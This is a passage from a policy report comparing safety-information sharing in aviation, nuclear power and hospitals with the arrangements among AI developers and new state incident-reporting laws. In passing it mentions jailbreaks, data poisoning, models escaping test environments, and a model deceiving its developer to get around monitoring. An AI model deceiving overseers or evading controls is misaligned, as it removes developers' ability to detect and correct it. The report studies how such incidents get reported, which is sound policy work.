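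The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) decides how to respond to patterns in the safety data. Airlines, Boeing and the pilots' union formed a joint safety team in January 1997, according to Bozin's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team*, and industry and the FAA formed CAST later that year. By 2018 its members had adopted more than 100 safety measures, the last 22 based on data from the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) program, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018).

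Airlines adopt these measures voluntarily, but FAA inspectors check whether an airline that ignores one has assessed the risk, and may watch it more closely if it hasn't. Since March 2018, every scheduled airline has also had to run a formal system for finding and managing its own risks. Aviation's voluntary exchange therefore depends on a regulator that can stop an airline from flying.

### One hazard, from report to remedy

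Airliners carry a device that warns the crew when they are flying too close to the ground. In the 2000s, pilots landing at airports near mountains reported a worrying number of these warnings, many when the aircraft was in no danger. False alarms are a hazard because crews learn to ignore the warnings. Southwest Airlines found that some of its crews carried on despite them.

In 2008, ASIAS analysts found part of the explanation for the alarms near Oakland, California. Air traffic controllers may not direct an aircraft below a set altitude in each area, and the FAA had calculated some of these minimum altitudes badly. The FAA then searched for the same pattern at every airport with airline service. An airline that studied only its own flights could count the alarms but could not find this cause, and no airline could have fixed the problem, because only the FAA could change the altitudes.

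On 6 August 2009, CAST adopted a remedy that gave the FAA's air traffic branch a year to study the worst sites and another year to change the altitudes. CAST's *Minimum Vectoring Altitude (MVA) Reevaluation* (2018) records both steps as complete and puts staffing for the whole job at the equivalent of two full-time people. CAST also wanted airlines to update the device's software and fit satellite positioning.

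An FAA official predicted that the full set of measures could remove more than 98% of the needless alarms. The FAA later reported a drop but did not give its size. Nobody can tell how many crashes, if any, the change prevented. But the pilots who had complained could see the result, which gave them a good reason to report the next problem.

### How much credit reporting deserves

The risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to the FAA, and deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95% over the two decades to 2018. American airlines had 2,251 fewer deaths than predicted between 1998 and 2015, according to a chart published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency.

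These figures often appear alongside CAST and ASIAS, but ASIAS can have contributed very little to the 83%, because it started only in October 2007. The FAA also credits new aircraft and regulations, and the ICAO chart marks the arrival of better simulators. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 2026* (2026) credits both technology and a good safety culture. Even the terrain warning device, which the FAA says has virtually eliminated one of the main kinds of crash, became standard partly because a regulation required it. Information sharing was used later to correct the device's false alarms.

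Flying was also getting safer long before CAST existed. Arnold Barnett, a professor at MIT, calculates that it has become roughly twice as safe every decade since the 1960s. Worldwide, one passenger died for every 750,000 boardings in 1978–1987 and one for every 1.3 million in 1988–1997, according to MIT News. In 2018–2022, it was one for every 13.7 million.

If the American risk would have halved between 1998 and 2008 anyway, CAST and everything else new in that decade account for 33 percentage points of the 83% fall, or about 40% of the improvement. This calculation is rough because it applies a worldwide trend to one country, and because a single large crash can shift the figures for a whole decade. CAST probably saved lives, but a good deal fewer than the headline figure suggests.

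### The collision that everyone had reported

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. It was the deadliest US airline accident since 2001, and safety reporting systems already contained many warnings about the area.

The NTSB's chair, Homendy (2026), told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airliners near the airport through their airlines' own programmes between February 2020 and October 2024. Radar showed helicopters on two routes passing within 500 feet of airliners between five and six times a month. Another FAA system automatically flagged 874 risky events in the area between June 2022 and May 2025, but reviewers, who were mostly checking whether anyone had broken a rule,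 classified none of them as a near collision.

The information often failed to reach the people who could have used it. The Army did not take part in ASIAS, and helicopter operators were largely unaware that they kept setting off collision warnings in airliners' cockpits. One operator changed its procedures as soon as it found out. A duty to attend might have helped, since the Army would have had to take part.

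More reports would probably have made little difference, because the FAA had plenty and did not act on them. After a near collision in 2013, a group of the airport's controllers proposed moving the helicopter route or closing part of it. Their superiors did neither, and group members recalled getting little explanation. The controllers also asked the FAA to mark the danger spots on pilots' charts, but it refused, saying that "hotspots" were for traffic on the ground. Six weeks after the collision, the FAA removed that section of the route. The NTSB's finding of probable cause included the FAA's failure to review available data and act on recommendations.

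As early as 2009, ASIAS analysts had mapped 38,100 collision warnings across the country and noticed that helicopters contributed to them. The FAA official in charge predicted that this problem would be much harder to solve than the terrain alarms because the airspace was so crowded. A forum of experts works well when the remedy needs two members of staff and nobody loses by it, but the remedy around Washington required someone to give up airspace.

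Confidentiality can also hide inaction. The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) concerns a new body that grew out of ASIAS's executive board and brings together several industry safety teams. The FAA proposed to shield what members volunteer to it from public requests, except in cases of crime, falsification or recklessness. The protection would have no time limit and would cover information on whether a company had adopted a recommended fix. Companies may speak more freely as a result, but outsiders couldn't check whether they had acted on the recommendations.

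### Europe makes the reports compulsory

The European Union has required aviation workers and companies to report specified safety events since a directive of 2003. When the European Commission proposed a replacement in 2012, it acknowledged that the duty had produced disappointing results. Workers feared punishment, many reports were incomplete, and national authorities made too little use of the ones they had.

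Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, kept the duty to report and tried to fix the other parts of the system. A pilot, controller or mechanic has 72 hours to report a listed event, and the employer then has 72 hours to notify the national authority. If the employer finds a real or possible risk, it must generally send its final analysis within three months. Employers may not punish staff for what they report, except for deliberate wrongdoing or very serious negligence. The reports go into a shared European database, and each country must also run a voluntary channel for events not on the list.

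Europe therefore added American-style protection to a compulsory system, which suggests that a system can both compel people to report and protect them when they do. It is much harder to tell whether compulsion made flying safer. In the ICAO figures, which predate the regulation but not the 2003 directive, the two systems had almost the same results despite their different rules. The long-run accident rate fell from 0.6 to 0.4 per million landings in the United States and Canada, and from 0.7 to 0.5 in Europe.

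### A private club that nuclear companies can't refuse

In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, but they noticed in time. Nobody told the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. In March 1979 they made the same mistake, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

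Nine months later, American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends its own staff and engineers from other companies to inspect every plant, grades each from 1 to 5, and circulates lessons from equipment failures and near misses. INPO is private and no law requires companies to join, but every American company that runs a nuclear plant is a member.

Several forms of pressure keep nuclear operators in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The industry's mutual insurer requires membership and considers a plant's INPO grades when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can shut a plant down, accepts INPO's accreditation of training programmes as one way of meeting its rules. Chief executives also learn each other's grades at a private meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who would suffer if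 it failed.

Nuclear plant operators are financially exposed to one another's accidents, which fits the title of Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), *Hostages of Each Other*. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, all operators share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor.

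Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depended on these outside pressures. INPO criticised the plant's managers for years, with little effect. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been asleep in the control room and closed the plant, which stopped it from earning money. INPO then told the company's directors that the recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's top two executives soon left.

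Emergency shutdowns, a common measure of how well a plant runs, fell from about seven a year at a typical American reactor in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. INPO deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and companies had strong commercial reasons to keep their reactors running.

INPO keeps its grades and inspection reports from the public. It volunteered some of its reports on events to the NRC on condition that the agency did not release them, and in 1992 a federal appeals court rejected a consumer group's challenge to that arrangement. The court gave volunteered information more protection than information an agency had compelled. The NRC could have demanded the reports, but it expected better ones if INPO provided them voluntarily.

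### Do AI developers share a common fate?

People who want an INPO for AI argue that one developer's disaster would hurt all the others. If a model helped someone cause mass deaths, voters and lawmakers might not care which company had trained it and could restrict the whole industry.

The argument is weaker for most of what an AI forum would handle. When the man in the earlier example uses a chatbot to attack hospitals, the chatbot's developer looks bad and its competitors can advertise their better safeguards. Customers can change chatbots in minutes. An American household in 1979 could usually buy electricity from only one company, so the owner of a well-run reactor could not win customers from the owner of Three Mile Island.

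An arrangement like INPO's can survive competition. Many American nuclear plants began selling power in competitive markets around 2000, and INPO continued to operate. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found no sign that plants became less safe after their owners sold them to companies operating in those markets. But by then INPO was two decades old, and the insurer, the regulator and the cost-sharing arrangement were all in place.

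AI developers don't share the cost of accidents in this way. Nuclear companies would probably have feared another accident even without a shared cost, but Congress and the insurer turned a vague fear for the industry's reputation into a sum that each company could calculate. In the worst cases, an accident at one AI developer may well harm them all. In ordinary cases it doesn't, unless a law or an insurance arrangement makes them share the costs.

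### Hospitals that never noticed the harm

American hospitals have reporting systems, a federal duty to track harm to patients, and legal protection for some of what they share. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services tested how well the reporting systems detected harm. Reviewers took a sample of older and disabled patients who had left hospital in October 2008, searched their medical records for harm caused by their care, and then asked the hospitals which of those events their reporting systems had recorded.

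The hospitals' systems had recorded only 14% of the events that harmed patients, according to the inspector general's report of January 2012. Staff hadn't thought of most of the unrecorded events as something to report. About a quarter of all the events were of a kind that staff usually reported but hadn't this time.

State laws did not help much. In July 2012 the inspector general reported that about 60% of the harmful events had happened in states with a system for reporting them. Only 12% of all events met those states' definitions of a reportable event, and hospitals had reported just 1%, or about one reportable event in twelve. The hospitals' own systems had missed most of the events that they should have passed on, so hospitals were mostly not hiding what they knew.

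This is a serious problem for the theory that fines increase reporting. A fine can persuade a company to hand over what it has found, but a hospital can't report an injury that its staff regarded as a normal complication. The inspector general repeated the review for patients treated in October 2018 and found that hospitals still missed half of the harm. That looks like progress on detection, although the two reviews may have counted harm slightly differently. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did catch, and fewer still led to changes.

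Legal protection has not solved the problems with hospital reporting either. A 2005 law lets hospitals share reports confidentially with outside patient safety organisations. In 2019 the inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with one, and that nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable. But hospitals described events in different formats, which made it difficult to combine their reports nationally.

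Collisions between aircraft and birds show how much easier reporting is when everyone recognises the event. American airlines do not have to report bird strikes, yet Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems receive reports of 91% of those involving commercial aircraft. A strike often leaves blood or a dent, and reporting it does not require anyone to admit a mistake.

### Conditions that AI developers do not yet meet

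Aviation and nuclear power both give reports to analysts who understand the technology and can't fine anyone. Both protect the people who report, and contributors can often see that a report led to a change. A law could copy these features for AI, but other conditions are harder to create.

One is an agreed definition of failure. ASIAS analysts and 22 airlines worked out together what counts as an unstable approach. For example, an approach is unstable if the plane flies more than 30 knots above the target speed for at least three seconds while below 500 feet. Even then, Southwest's safety managers found the comparisons harder than they had expected, because airlines fly different aircraft and record different data. According to Wei and Heim, there was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. A developer's staff could easily treat a model's deception in a test as normal, as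 nurses and doctors did with harm to their patients.

Aviation also has a large number of similar events to learn from. By 2009 ASIAS held data from more than 5 million flights, many of them by the same types of aircraft into the same airports. Fatal accidents are too rare to teach much; the world's airlines had only seven in 2024, according to Flight Safety Foundation. AI misuse may produce a comparable number of similar events, because many people try similar tricks on several chatbots. Escapes from test environments are much rarer, and by the time a second one happens, the developer may have replaced the model involved in the first.

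Pilots and mechanics report directly to ASRS, and their employers can't edit what they write. In a forum of AI developers, companies would submit the reports, probably after their lawyers had read them, and might leave out the details of an incident that their engineers found most alarming.

Finally, aviation and medicine have records that can reveal what nobody reported. Radar showed how often helicopters came too close to airliners, and patients' charts showed how much harm the hospitals had missed. A reviewer could sample AI developers' logs of what users asked and what models did in much the same way. But the developers control those logs, and users have good reasons not to want strangers reading them.

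## What AI developers have shared voluntarily since 2023

In July 2023, seven AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including a promise to share safety information. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Since then, developers have signed a sharing agreement among themselves and opened several channels to the US government. Outsiders know these channels exist but can see very little of the information shared through them.

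### The White House commitments

In one of the eight commitments, the companies agreed to "work toward" telling each other and governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They also agreed to set up or join a forum for developing shared standards, where they could also exchange information on new threats. The commitment had no deadline and required no proof, so a company could arguably keep much of it just by attending meetings.

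*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the 16 signatories had kept their commitments. It turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, four of them on information sharing. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team discussed the disagreements.

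| Indicator | Companies that earned the point | Share of the 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares non-public information with other companies | 9 | 56.3% |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 | 12.5% |
| Belongs to a forum or similar mechanism | 16 | 100% |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 | 43.8% |

All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies used the consortium to pass on confidential information, so membership earned them no points on the other three indicators. This roughly fits the economic models, since joining is a small burden and doesn't require a company to tell its rivals anything.

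Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing with government. Both had signed memoranda that let the institute test their models directly.

The 56.3% for sharing with other companies is probably too high. Amazon, for example, earned its point by belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, but the forum's members did not sign their sharing agreement until March 2025, almost three months after the study's cut-off date. Six of the nine companies that earned this point were forum members. If all six earned it through membership, only IBM, Salesforce and Scale AI had other evidence of sharing. The forum's members may well have exchanged information less formally before 2025, but membership doesn't show that they did.

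A score of zero is also weak evidence that a company shared nothing. The companies had promised to share information, not to publish an account of it, and some may not be free to disclose what they told a government. Meta mistakenly counted its public releases about its models as information sharing. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for these because a competitor could read them without any arrangement to share.

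An earlier review by the journalist Melissa Heikkilä for MIT Technology Review reached a similar result by asking the companies. Six of the first seven signatories replied. According to Wang and colleagues, Heikkilä found evidence of progress on testing models and watermarking their output, but less on information sharing.

### What companies promise in their safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of these policies against 65 criteria. One criterion covered sharing information with other companies and governments, and a high score required a firm commitment that specified what the company would share and with whom.

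Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, scored 90%. Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed more than its standard level of protection. It also promised to tell AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum about capabilities that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. G42 promised to share threat intelligence with industry partners and to give the United Arab Emirates government more detail. Amazon scored 75% for describing how it exchanges threat patterns with other developers and with agencies.

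Seven of the 12 companies did much worse, scoring 25% or less, usually because they wrote that they "may" share information or "aim to", or because they planned to get advice from outsiders without sharing any information with them. Google DeepMind, which scored 50%, listed what it would share but described the recipients only in vague terms such as "appropriate government authorities".

OpenAI scored 10% here, although it had earned all four points for information sharing in the study of the White House commitments. The two results are compatible because OpenAI had a testing agreement and belonged to the relevant bodies, but its framework did not specify what information it would share. A company in that position may share a great deal and still be free to stop without breaking a promise.

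Companies can also weaken their promises. In its February 2025 framework, xAI committed to notify law enforcement "immediately". In the August version, it wrote only that it "may notify" them. Stelling and colleagues lowered xAI's score for information sharing because of the change, for which they found no clear justification. They also warned that a company's practice may not match its published framework. xAI could have kept its old practice while softening the text, but nobody outside the company could hold it to that practice.

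### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The agreement of March 2025 is the most developed exchange between rival AI companies. All six members of the forum have joined it, according to Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, which the forum's director gave to a House subcommittee in June. It covers three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists with examples:

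- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards. Examples include jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules, and data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share details of the people responsible and threat indicators.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

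The man in the earlier example, who used a chatbot to break into hospital networks, fits this list only partly. If he got past the chatbot's safeguards with a jailbreak, the company could share the jailbreak as a vulnerability. It could perhaps also share his payment card details, if it regarded the jailbreak as an attempt to manipulate the model. But if the chatbot helped him because his requests looked like ordinary programming, it is less clear that the agreement covers him at all. In practice, the members may read the categories more broadly.

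The third category goes beyond hazard information. A developer that reports a new hacking ability also tells its rivals how good its models have become, which can make a close race more dangerous. To address this, the agreement limits members to nine uses of what they receive, according to the Frontier Model Forum. All nine concern safety or security, and they include detecting threats, testing models and improving safeguards. These limits should stop a member from openly copying a rival's research, but they can't stop its executives from knowing that the rival is ahead.

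As of May 2026, more than a year after the agreement was signed, only the six member companies received the information. The Frontier Model Forum had announced plans in a February update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, to try sharing with other companies, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still exploring how to share with governments.

The Frontier Model Forum reports good results, but only in general terms. Members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and the forum credits the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Members have also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for requests in biology and cybersecurity that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes, which is useful and required more cooperation than sharing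 a list of network addresses.

The forum hasn't published how many reports members have sent, who sent them or how quickly they arrived. It also hasn't described a case in which one member's warning helped another stop an attack. Some of this secrecy is sensible, because attackers could learn what to avoid from a detailed account of a successful warning, but publishing yearly totals would carry much less risk.

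The missing figures matter because Automated Indicator Sharing also appeared to be working well in 2024, until auditors showed that one company had supplied most of its data. Based on the published evidence, the forum could likewise depend on one member, or all six companies could be sending each other candid reports every week.

### Agreements to test models

Several developers have agreed to let the US government test their models, and these agreements are the main voluntary channel between individual companies and the state. Meserole notes that OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first memoranda, and that the Commerce Department then reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to review models for national security before their release. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to negotiate more such early access. The order also rules out compulsory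 licensing, according to the National Law Review.

Testing lets officials try a model themselves instead of relying on the company's description in a written report. But a test before release shows only what the model can do, not what users later do with it. Each agreement is also only between one company and the government. If testers find the same weakness in two companies' models, the agency can tell both, but neither company has a right to know what the agency found in the other's model.

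More access has not kept policymakers well informed. In June 2026, Meserole told Congress that the hacking skills of the newest models had followed a trend visible for nearly two years. In early 2025, for example, researchers predicted that the best score on a software engineering test would reach 87% a year later. Leading models scored about 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos later reached 93%. Yet Meserole said that policymakers' awareness of the trend was relatively low and that the newest models had surprised some of them.

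Much of the evidence for that trend was public, so secrecy can't be the main explanation. Aviation authorities similarly had warnings about helicopters near Washington's airport and did not act on them. A forum that only gave government more information might not have helped unless someone in government had the job of interpreting it.

Meserole wants Congress to strengthen the existing channels and argues that this would be faster than building new institutions. That is plausible for the six companies that already have a trusted channel, but the proposal offers less to developers outside the forum, which don't have one.

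### Gold Eagle

The order of 2 June also produced Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Section 2(d) required the Treasury to create it with voluntary help from AI developers and the operators of critical infrastructure. The Treasury runs it with CISA and the Department of War, and the White House launched it on 14 July 2026.

AI models now find software flaws faster than people can sort through them, and several researchers may report the same flaw. Gold Eagle receives these reports, checks that the flaws are real and removes duplicates. A report that passes opens a case in VINCE, the system CISA already used to coordinate the disclosure and repair of vulnerabilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. The aim is to warn the software's maker and users of a confirmed flaw before an attacker finds it.

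Gold Eagle therefore handles software flaws that AI finds more than failures of AI itself. If a model finds a flaw in a hospital's database software, that flaw belongs in Gold Eagle. If someone persuades a model to exploit the flaw, Gold Eagle might receive a report of it, but has no obvious place for the person's account details or an explanation of why the model helped. A developer would have nothing to submit if its model deceived its testers.

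It is hard to tell who takes part in Gold Eagle. In its launch statement, the White House (2026) mentioned open-source software partners and critical infrastructure companies but named none of them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* also described the participants as unnamed.

The results are just as unclear. The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive vulnerabilities and rank them by urgency, but it gave no numbers. There still seem to be no public figures for how many reports have arrived or how many repairs they have led to. A month after the launch, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to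 fix first. That would be useful, since a company with hundreds of known flaws can't repair them all at once.

Companies also had legal reasons to hesitate. At the launch, the main protections for sharing cyber threat information with the government were due to expire in 11 weeks, on 30 September, according to the National Law Review. In September, Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* still listed liability and confidentiality among the issues companies should consider before taking part. By then, the Linux Foundation and other private groups were running alternative projects to find and fix vulnerabilities with AI.

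### The missing AI-ISAC and the European code

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had already called for something closer to a forum, an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC) led by the Department of Homeland Security. The center could have collected reports of threats against AI systems from many industries, not just six developers. It does not appear to have opened by December 2026, and Trout and colleagues still recommended one in their 2026 report on insurance.

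Gold Eagle is not a substitute for the AI-ISAC, because it processes individual software flaws rather than information about attackers and their methods. Its launch may have made the AI-ISAC seem less urgent, although nothing public shows that this is why the AI-ISAC stalled.

In Europe, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework that meets certain standards. Companies can choose not to sign, but they must still meet the legal duties behind the code. The AI Office appears to bring the signatories together in a taskforce, which would make it a standing group where competitors meet with a regulator. However, the taskforce seems to be meant for discussing how to apply the code, and there is no public sign that members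 use it to warn each other about abusers or incidents.

### Distillation

Developers have unusually good reasons to share information about distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The labs that copy their models compete with all of them, and a company that reports an attempt to copy its model looks more like a victim than a culprit. Meserole adds that distillation is a safety risk because the copy acquires the original model's abilities but not its safeguards, so once someone releases it openly, anyone can use those abilities for an attack.

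Even so, the public record consists mostly of separate statements. On 12 February 2026, Google published a statement on distillation and OpenAI described the problem in a letter to a House committee. Anthropic published its own statement 11 days later. Congress and the public can learn from these documents that the problem exists, but a competitor trying to block the next attempt needs details of the accounts involved while those accounts are still active.

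Members could share those details through the Frontier Model Forum, since its category of threats includes unauthorised access. They may already do so, but the Forum's published descriptions of the agreement don't mention distillation. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what competition law and export controls allow companies to share, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. This suggests that legal doubt was still holding back some sharing 15 months after the members signed an agreement designed to comply with competition law. It is some of the better evidence that companies fear legal risk, because embarrassment explains so little of any reluctance to share information about distillation.

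### The talks of September 2026

Chris Lehane of OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were holding safety talks, which take place outside the forum. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*, a spokesperson said the talks had been under way since July, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body for AI. Earlier in September, Lehane had written that OpenAI would help build voluntary industry standards "with or without government support", to complement compulsory rules.

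The companies have revealed little about the content of their talks. The talks seem to concern cooperation on safety, not an agreement to slow down, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not respond to requests for comment, NDTV Profit reported, so the public account comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

Lehane compared the talks to the way airlines help each other with safety. The comparison is premature, because nothing public suggests that the three developers have set up anything like aviation's shared data analysis or its independent channel for pilots. Agreeing on standards is useful, but three companies could write a good standard for testing models without telling each other about a test that went wrong.

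The talks show that the leading companies were willing to meet even without an antitrust waiver, but only half of the forum's members took part. If the most sensitive conversations move to a smaller group, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could still have a formal agreement but learn less from it.

### What security experts want next

Experts in AI security still regard information sharing as a gap. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society for *AI Security Priorities*. They collected possible priorities through interviews, then held a workshop where 14 participants refined and scored the list. Seven more experts judged how hard each item would be to carry out.

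The experts ranked building trusted systems for sharing threats, incidents and lessons second in importance, behind a national strategy for deterring attacks on AI, but sixth in cost-effectiveness. The cost-effectiveness ranking combined an item's importance with the effort it would take and how much others were already doing about it. Effort included both money and the difficulty of getting organisations to coordinate. A library of security resources, which a single organisation could build without its rivals' cooperation, ranked first in cost-effectiveness.

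The lower rank could mean that the experts thought sharing would be hard to organise, or that the Frontier Model Forum and others had already begun it. The combined score doesn't distinguish between the two. The experts still placed sharing near the top of the list about a year after the forum's members had signed their agreement, which suggests that they did not think the agreement was enough.

The survey's sample was small, and other experts might have chosen differently. Some of the researchers work for Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, and they acknowledge that several of their recommendations could bring it business. They don't list information sharing among those recommendations, so the conflict of interest matters less here. A more basic limit is that the experts ranked better sharing as a goal but did not vote on whether the law should require it.

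### How far the exchange reaches

| Channel | Who contributes | What they contribute | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six large developers | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | The same six developers |
| CAISI testing agreements | Individual developers | Access to models | The US government |
| Gold Eagle | Agencies and unnamed organisations | Software vulnerabilities | Software makers, operators and agencies |
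| Talks of September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Ideas for safety standards, as far as is public | Each other |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories | Safety frameworks | The AI Office |

Sixteen companies made the White House commitments, but only six have signed the forum's agreement. xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, has let the government test its models but remains outside the forum, as do Cohere and the Chinese developers. An abuser banned by one of the six can move to a company that receives none of the members' warnings.

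Outsiders can't tell whether warnings arrive in time, because none of the channels publishes how long they take. In the Hugging Face break-in, one of the few cases with public dates, OpenAI made its disclosure five days after Hugging Face did. Hugging Face was not a member of the forum, so even an immediate exchange between members would not have warned it.

Information can flow both ways between the forum's members, but between companies and government it mostly flows towards the government. Gold Eagle should report confirmed software flaws back to developers, but developers also need to know which foreign intelligence services are trying to steal their models and how. Gekker and colleagues list sharing classified intelligence with AI developers among the arrangements that still need to be built.

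The largest gap is in what companies share about their own failures. The Frontier Model Forum has argued that voluntary channels suit near misses better than compulsory reports do, yet its agreement has no category for incidents or near misses. A member can share the jailbreak an attacker used without mentioning that its monitoring missed the attacker for three weeks, or report that a model has become good at hacking without mentioning that the model escaped a test environment. Members may volunteer these accounts anyway, but the examples they have publicised are jailbreaks, vulnerabilities and safety procedures, which are much easier to share with a competitor.

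## What compulsory AI incident reporting has produced

AI developers have no clear place in their voluntary channels to report their own failures. California has required developers to report the worst of these failures since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. The best test of these laws so far is an incident that California officials decided did not have to be reported.

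### Three states with one definition

All three laws apply to frontier developers, which they define as developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the state can fine only large ones for failing to do so.

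The three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
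- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

The first three require actual harm. If thieves copied the weights of even the most capable model, the developer would not have to file an incident report unless someone was hurt.

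The laws differ more in their deadlines and penalties. The table draws on the text of California's law and on two law firms' summaries, Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
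| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours, on the same basis |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
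| First anonymised summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | From January 2029 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states give the developer 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

The reports can be very short. California requires the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. New York's new office can ask for more, because the law lets it write rules about what companies must disclose after an incident.

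Laube and Böhme's model suggests that a fine has little effect unless someone can detect unreported incidents. If California had a one-in-ten chance of detecting one, its maximum fine of $1 million would cost a company $100,000 on average, a trivial sum for a business with revenue above $500 million. SB 53 provides no inspectors or audits. It relies mainly on employees to reveal unreported incidents, and protects those who work on safety incidents if they take serious concerns to the attorney general or a federal authority. From 2028, Illinois will require yearly independent audits of whether large developers follow their own safety frameworks, including their procedures for handling incidents. Auditors might therefore find incidents that a developer failed to report.

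The European Union's duty is broader in some respects. Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Their providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, with no billion-dollar minimum. The Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for companies that sign it, including five for a serious cybersecurity breach. However, the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it is unclear how far the duty covers failures inside a developer's own lab.

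### No published count

Outsiders can't tell how many reports the California law has produced. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the official page that directs developers to the reporting portal, gives no figures. The state's first summary is due from 1 January 2027 and will contain only anonymised, combined information. The AI Office does not appear to have published a count either.

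California may well have received no incident reports. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, covered a legislative hearing of 10 August for Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds for an incident report when the law passed, and that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". If the state has received no reports, that could mean that nothing reportable happened or that companies failed to report incidents, and a yearly total would not show which.

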